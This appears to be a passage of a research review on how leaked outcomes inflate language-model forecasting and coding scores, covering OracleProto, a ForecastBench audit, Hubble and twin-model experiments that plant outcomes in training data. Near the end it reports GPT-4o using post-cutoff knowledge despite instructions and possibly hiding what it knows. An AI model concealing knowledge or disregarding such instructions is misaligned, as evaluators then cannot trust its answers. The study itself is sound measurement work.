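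The outcomes influenced the choice of questions in this evaluation, which Ye and colleagues call leakage-free. They had a language model check how strongly the archive supported the side that turned out to be right, and kept only questions with strong evidence for that side. This favours questions on which reading Reddit leads to the correct answer. The test prevents models from recalling outcomes, but it probably overstates how much the archive would help on a typical question.

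*OracleProto* combines a cutoff check with date-limited search and a filter that screens each search result. It allows a question only if the model's recorded cutoff is no later than the forecast's as-of date, which is one day before the outcome. The filter is given neither the question nor the answer. The test has 300 questions settled between March and September 2026.

Four models answered the questions under three conditions. Kimi K2.5 scored 41 out of 100 without search, 73 with date-limited search, and 58 with date-limited search and the filter. Random guessing would score about 34. The other three models followed the same pattern, and their low scores without search suggest that they had not memorised many of the outcomes.

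The drop from 73 to 58 overstates the leakage, because the filter removed more than half of the search results, including legitimate schedules and speculation. An audit of 10,000 results that had passed the filter in the main test still found later facts in 1.37% of them. If a model reads eight results per forecast and the leaks are independent, it would see at least one leak in about one forecast in ten.

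*OracleProto* also depends on the recorded cutoffs, which its developers call a proxy for what the models know. A model whose training data extend past September 2026 could not be tested on any of the 300 questions.

### Which remedies remove the outcome

Training a model only on text from before an event keeps the outcome out of its weights. Asking an existing model about events after its release has the same effect and lets researchers test much stronger models, but it limits them to recent questions. *OracleProto* relies on such questions to keep models from recalling outcomes, and its filter removes information only from the search results.

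Telling a model to ignore later events, hiding names and checking claims all leave the model's weights unchanged. These methods can make a model rely less on what it remembers, but they mainly change the question or the written reasoning. Li and colleagues' results show that a forecast can use leaked information even when the written reasoning shows no sign of it. Researchers who must use older questions can check whether memory has raised a model's scores by repeating Li and colleagues' comparison of models with different training cutoffs.

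## An audit of ForecastBench: how much leakage inflates a score

Comparing models with different training cutoffs can show that memory raised a score, but correcting the score requires knowing by how much. Zhang and Stadie tried to measure this with 1,646 settled yes-or-no questions from the archive of ForecastBench, a live test, with outcomes dating from July 2024 to July 2026. Leakage is a risk when someone puts these old questions to a newer model, as the audit did, but it was not a risk for ForecastBench's own leaderboard.

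### A false alarm

Zhang and Stadie ran a version of the usual before-and-after check that should have found no difference. For each of five leading models, they kept only questions that had settled at least 30 days after the model's cutoff, split them at the middle date, and compared the two halves.

They scored each forecast by how much it improved on the crowd forecast, which makes some allowance for hard questions:

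(crowd forecast − outcome)² − (model's forecast − outcome)²

GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. None of the outcomes should have been in the training data, yet an auditor would normally read such a gap as a sign of leakage. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only 0.017.

The likely cause is recency, a model's legitimate knowledge of the period around its cutoff. GPT-5 had the oldest cutoff, so its questions covered about 21 months, and its knowledge was much more out of date by the end of that period. MiniMax-M3's questions covered only about five months. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to those five months, every gap shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008.

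They also take the gap's disappearance as evidence that the stated cutoffs are right, but this evidence is weak. If GPT-5's training data had really run to December 2024 instead of September, the model could have learned some of the outcomes in its longer window, and the gap would still have vanished in a window that starts in March 2026. However, such errors would have to affect four models, so recency is the simpler explanation.

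A study of inflation forecasts has the same ambiguity. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT's simulated forecasts of past US inflation were about as good as existing benchmarks, while its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and stale. ChatGPT may have remembered the past figures, but its knowledge was also out of date when it made the real-time forecasts, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop in accuracy.

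### Why more questions don't narrow the range

Suppose a model has an average Brier score of m on questions that settled before its cutoff. Call m₀ the score it would have had using only legitimate information. This honest score depends on the model's skill and on recency. Leakage makes the observed score better, and therefore lower, so the inflation is

B = m₀ − m

The researcher can calculate m but never sees m₀. Zhang and Stadie assume only that leakage does not worsen the scores from before the cutoff and that it stops at the cutoff. They prove that the scores are then compatible with every value in the range

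0 ≤ B ≤ 1 − m

If m is 0.15, the model may be an excellent forecaster with an honest score of 0.15 and no leakage, or it may have an honest score of 0.22 and an inflation of 0.07. Its forecasts and the outcomes would look the same in both cases. Scores from after the cutoff don't show which explanation is right, because the honest score can change over time. If the model scored 0.22 on the later questions, the leak might have stopped or the model's knowledge might have become outdated.

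A million more questions would give a very precise estimate of m, but the range would still run from 0 to 0.85. The uncertainty remains because the honest score is unknown, and asking the same model more questions does not reveal it.

The top of the range is unrealistic, since it requires a model without leaked information to be certain and wrong every time. If such a model would do no worse than always answering 50%, its score would be at most 0.25 and the inflation at most 0.10. That upper limit is still five times the 0.020 gap between the best language model and superforecasters in 2025.

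### The inflation formula

To work out how much a hint is worth, Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information pulls a forecast part of the way from the honest forecast towards the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is the share of the distance covered, from 0 (no leakage) to 1 (the model gives the outcome with certainty). The remaining error is then 1 − w times the honest error. The Brier score squares the error, so if b₀ is the honest Brier score on the question, the leaked score is (1 − w)²b₀. The saving is

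b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀w(2 − w)

In the opening recession example, b₀ was 0.49 and the hint moved the forecast halfway to the outcome (w = 0.5), which lowered the score by 0.49 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.3675. That is three quarters of the reduction that perfect memory would give. With w = 0.3, the reduction is still 51% of the maximum. Squaring penalises large errors heavily, so the first part of the correction lowers the score the most.

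The formula also implies that leakage helps most where the honest forecast was badly wrong. If an honest forecaster gives 90% to an event that happens, b₀ is 0.01, so remembering the outcome can lower the Brier score by at most 0.01. A model may therefore remember hundreds of unsurprising outcomes with little effect on its average score, while remembering a few surprising ones changes it a lot.

The assumption fails if the leaked information is misleading. A model's training data might include an early estimate that showed the economy shrinking but not the later revision that showed growth. The early estimate would then move the forecast away from the final outcome. The formula also depends on the Brier score. For a programming test that a model passes or fails, with a chance p₀ of passing without leakage, the inflation is w(1 − p₀), so half the leaked information gives half the possible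 gain.

### A jump at the cutoff

Measuring the inflation requires something besides the model's own scores. One option is a known training cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually from one month to the next, whereas a model can't remember outcomes from after its training data end. A sudden worsening at the cutoff therefore suggests leakage. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity:

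J = Brier score just after the cutoff − Brier score just before it

If a model's average score is 0.15 just before the cutoff and 0.20 just after it, the estimated leakage at that point is 0.05. The method assumes that nothing else, such as the mix of questions, changes abruptly on that date.

An incorrect cutoff date can hide the jump, and two features of real news can shrink or hide it. Some outcomes from just after the cutoff are nearly certain beforehand, for example when one candidate has a huge lead in the polls, so the model does well on them without leakage. Events from just before the cutoff may hardly appear in the training data, because people had little time to write about them online.

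The jump also measures leakage only for questions near the cutoff. To estimate leakage on all the earlier questions, an auditor has to extend the trend in post-cutoff scores backwards. When Zhang and Stadie tried this for a version of GPT-4o on programming problems, the estimated correction ranged from −0.175 to +0.102, depending on the curve they fitted and the period they used, so they report only the jump.

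### A comparison with a clean model

The other option is to compare the target with a second model that could not have learned any of the outcomes. Both models answer questions from before and after the target's cutoff, and the auditor compares how much each model's score changes between the two periods, a method called difference-in-differences.

| Model | Brier score before | Brier score after | Change |
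|---|---|---|---|
| Model being audited | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Clean model | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

In this invented example, the clean model's score worsened by 0.03 without any leakage. The other model's score worsened by 0.06, so the estimated inflation is 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03, and its corrected score for the earlier questions is 0.14 + 0.03 = 0.17.

The clean model can be better or worse overall, because the method compares only changes in score. But it assumes that without leakage, both models' scores would change by the same amount. A very weak clean model breaks this assumption because it does badly on all the questions, however recent its knowledge is. Its score hardly changes, so the method counts the effect of the target's recent knowledge as leakage. A clean model whose knowledge ages faster than the target's hides a leak instead. An auditor can look for such differences on questions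 that are too new for either model to have memorised.

Zhang and Stadie also asked each question in several wordings and looked for a statistical trace of leakage in the answers. This test can detect leakage but not measure it, and on real forecasts the result depended on how they corrected the model's overconfidence. Their findings rely on the other two methods.

### Planted test questions in Hubble

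The surest way to check an estimate of leakage is to create the leak. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained pairs of language models from scratch on the same web text, but added test questions with their answers to only one model's training data. They randomly assigned each question to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

Zhang and Stadie reanalysed the results for the pair of 8-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens. The table shows the average gain across four tests, compared with questions the researchers had not inserted.

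| Copies of the question in training | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 20.7 |
| 64 | 38.0 |
| 256 | 40.3 |

The gains from 16 or more copies are far too large for easier questions to explain. The gain from one copy is less certain, because the clean model's accuracy varied by up to about 5 points between the groups on a single test.

Wei and colleagues found that models memorised test questions less well from the same number of copies when the rest of the training data was larger. In a set of smaller models, copies inserted only during the first quarter of training left no measurable memory at the end, while copies inserted in the last quarter had a stronger effect than copies spread throughout. Memorising questions brought little or no improvement on other questions from the same test. On WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, models did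 worse on memorised questions in a new format than on questions they had never seen.

*Hubble*'s questions have no dates, so the experiment can't test whether an estimator confuses leakage with recency.

### Planted outcomes in twin forecasters

For that test, Zhang and Stadie made two copies of the open model Qwen3.5-35B and trained both further on the same 95 million tokens. Most of the data was ordinary text, and the rest was news-style articles about forecasting questions that had settled before April 2026, the pretend cutoff.

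One twin received articles that stated the outcomes, and the other received the same articles with the outcomes removed. A second language model checked that a reader could answer the question from the first version but not from the second. Apart from the answers, the twins therefore gained similar background knowledge. The experiment used 988 questions on which the original model was not already confidently right, and each question was randomly assigned 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 articles.

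With no articles, the twins' Brier scores differed by −0.003, which is consistent with zero. One article improved the score by about 0.01, 16 articles by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. Background knowledge also helped. On the topics the articles covered, the twin without the outcomes beat the original model by 0.036.

Zhang and Stadie also used the twins to test b₀w(2 − w). They estimated w from how far the articles had moved the forecasts, then predicted the saving for five groups of questions, from easiest to hardest. With 64 articles per question, the actual saving rose from 0.010 in the easiest group to 0.128 in the hardest. The prediction fell within the 95% interval for four of the five groups with 16 articles per question and for three with 64.

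The formula's largest error was on the hardest questions, where it predicted too much inflation. Forecasts in the easier groups had moved about halfway to the truth, but those in the hardest group had moved only 16% of the way. Using a single average w for all questions hides this difference.

Zhang and Stadie also sorted the questions by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand, and the formula still fit poorly, so the poor fit is not simply a result of grouping questions by how wrong the clean twin turned out to be. At 64 articles, the saving on the most uncertain third was 0.053, less than half the predicted 0.127. At 16 articles, there was no saving on that third. The formula describes the general pattern well, but an auditor who used it to correct scores on hard questions would probably overcorrect.

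### When the jump is twice the inflation

The method found the leak in the right place, and it did not require knowing about the planted articles. The jump at the pretend cutoff was 0.052. In the twin without the outcomes, the jump was 0.012, which could be chance, and there was none at a false cutoff 120 days earlier.

But the average inflation across the 988 questions was only 0.024, less than half the jump. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no". The twin learned these answers, but it also gave lower probabilities in general, by 9 to 10 percentage points even on questions without articles. This barely hurt its score before the cutoff, when fewer than one in five outcomes was "yes". After the cutoff, 35.5% were "yes", and the lower probabilities worsened its score by 0.028.

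Zhang and Stadie attribute 0.025 of the 0.052 jump to memorised outcomes, 0.015 to this habit and 0.012 to the change that also appeared in the clean twin. None of the three is statistically significant alone. They conclude that a jump measures the total effect of contamination at the cutoff, including damage to later scores, so it can't simply be subtracted from a model's results. The habit may be weaker in ordinary models, whose training data are less repetitive than these articles.

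### No clear jump for four models

Zhang and Stadie then tested four commercial and open models whose leakage is unknown. They compared each model's performance in the 90 days before its cutoff with its performance in the 90 days after, then subtracted the corresponding change for Claude Opus 4.7 and MiniMax-M3. The result is the model's jump, and a positive jump means the model lost some of its advantage at its cutoff.

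| Model and cutoff | Jump (95% interval) | Smallest jump the test would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, March 2025 | −0.009 (−0.055 to 0.055) | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2025 | 0.022 (−0.092 to 0.066) | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4, August 2025 | −0.051 (−0.130 to 0.007) | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5, December 2025 | 0.034 (−0.007 to 0.070) | 0.053 |

None of the jumps is significant. However, the two comparison models have cutoffs in January 2026, so they may have memorised many of the same outcomes. Subtracting their scores can remove part of the leakage the test is meant to detect.

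A separate audit used GPT-5 as the clean model for five target models, with July 2025 as the dividing date. The targets' scores fell by 0.006 to 0.060 after that date. After Zhang and Stadie subtracted GPT-5's change, the leakage estimates ranged from −0.034 to 0.020, and none was significantly positive. Replacing GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the estimate for the main target, Qwen3.5, from 0.020 to 0.055, as expected when the clean model is a poor match for the target.

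The estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 were significantly below zero, which suggests that GPT-5's decline was too steep for a fair comparison. That would hide leakage in the other models as well. Qwen3.5's developers give only the year 2026 as its cutoff, so it may have memorised outcomes on both sides of July 2025.

### The jump for GPT-5.5

ForecastBench also keeps the forecasts that older models submitted before the outcomes existed. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's answers to the old questions with the stored forecasts from two older models in the same family, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1. Unlike answers from Claude Opus 4.7 or MiniMax-M3, these stored forecasts can't have been influenced by the results.

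GPT-5.5's advantage dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). Allowing for a gradual trend reduced the drop only to 0.074, so a trend does not explain it. Using a 120-day window instead of a 90-day one gave a drop of 0.061. The method also produced false changes of up to 0.048 at dates with no cutoff, which are smaller than the drop at the cutoff but large enough to be a concern.

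The evidence is weaker than the narrow interval suggests. Only 60 questions came from before the cutoff, compared with 339 after it. GPT-5.5 also answered in hindsight while related models had answered live, and the two procedures may give different results for reasons other than leakage. To check this, Zhang and Stadie compared DeepSeek-V3.1's hindsight answers with its own live ones. They found a jump of 0.031 on the same date, with an interval from −0.019 to 0.328. That interval includes both no effect and an effect large enough to explain the whole result for GPT-5.5.

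They describe the finding as a sign of leakage at the cutoff, not an accusation against OpenAI. That seems right, since ordinary news about how events turned out would be enough to cause it, and the twins' results suggest that the average inflation could be well below 0.078.

### Known contamination on LiveCodeBench

To check that the same method detects leakage, Zhang and Stadie applied it to LiveCodeBench's dated programming problems, where other evidence already points to leakage. GPT-4o's pass rate fell by 9.0 percentage points at its October 2023 cutoff, relative to models with cutoffs in 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model's pass rate changed significantly at any of the other five dates tested.

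GPT-4o's result holds when the comparison adjusts for difficulty, but Claude's becomes borderline. These cases are also less independent than the twins, because much of the evidence for contamination on LiveCodeBench was itself a drop in scores after the cutoff.

The audit did not clearly detect leakage in four newer models. GPT-5's estimate was −11.9 points, because the comparison models had improved much more than GPT-5 on the later problems. Leakage can't produce a result like that, so the comparison must have failed. A strongly negative estimate makes such a failure obvious, but a milder failure could be mistaken for an absence of leakage.

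### What a null result leaves open

The last column of the table for the four models gives the smallest jump that each test would detect four times out of five, which is 2.8 times the standard error. For DeepSeek-V3.1, a true jump of 0.077 would probably have produced a significant result, but one of 0.03 probably would not have.

The planted articles produced a jump of 0.052 in the twins, slightly below even the lowest of the four detection limits. The same tests could therefore easily have missed a leak as large as the planted one, which involved up to 64 articles per question.

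Even a very precise null result at the cutoff would not rule out leakage on older questions, because a model may know little about the last weeks before its cutoff but remember the previous year well. Zhang and Stadie therefore treat their null results as limits on the size of a jump at the cutoff, not as proof that a model is free of leakage. They recommend a live test when it is possible to wait for the outcomes.

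### A stricter impossibility result

*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) proves a related theorem about individual forecasts. Suppose a researcher asks a current model whether the economy would grow quickly in 2016, and tells it to use nothing from after 2015. If the model says yes, the researcher can't tell whether it followed the instruction, and so can't tell whether a version trained only on text up to 2015 would also have said yes. Asking in other ways only adds more answers with the same problem.

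The theorem also covers extra training meant to make a model forget. Nobody can tell from the model's answers alone whether this training removed the information or only taught the model not to reveal it. A wrong forecast doesn't show that the information is gone, since the model may be imitating what people believed at the time.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues found this problem in GPT-4o. The model recalled US unemployment rates from before its cutoff with an average error of 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.26 points for rates after it. When told to ignore everything after 2010, it still judged correctly whether quarterly growth had exceeded 2.5% in 98.0% of later cases. Its accuracy was 40% for quarters after its real cutoff, though there were only a handful of those.

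When only the system prompt told GPT-4o to pretend its cutoff was 2015, it answered correctly for all 31 later quarters. When the question repeated the instruction, it refused to answer for 22 of them and got five of the other nine right. By the theorem, this change could equally come from a model that obeys the cutoff or from one that knows the figures and acts as if it didn't. Removing identifying details was no safer, as GPT-4o recognised the furniture company Ethan Allen and the exact quarter from a statement stripped of names, numbers, places and dates.

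*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) accepts this evidence and tries to diagnose the bias instead of removing it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn against using a few recent questions to validate a large backtest. By their formula, if a model is right on 60% of 50 recent questions, a true 10-point drop from its earlier accuracy would be statistically significant only about 42% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 150 questions.

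They add that any gap becomes detectable with enough recent questions. That is true, but their calculation assumes that a model's ability without leakage stays constant over time. The false alarm at the start of the audit came from models whose knowledge had become outdated, so a gap can be real and precisely measured without leakage causing any of it.

Both theorems show that a model's answers alone are not enough to identify the effect of leakage. Zhang and Stadie can estimate the average effect by adding an assumption, such as a smooth decline in knowledge or a clean model that ages at the same rate. An estimated inflation of 0.03 may correct a model's overall Brier score, but it can't be used to work out what the model would have forecast for a particular recession if it had never read how the year ended.
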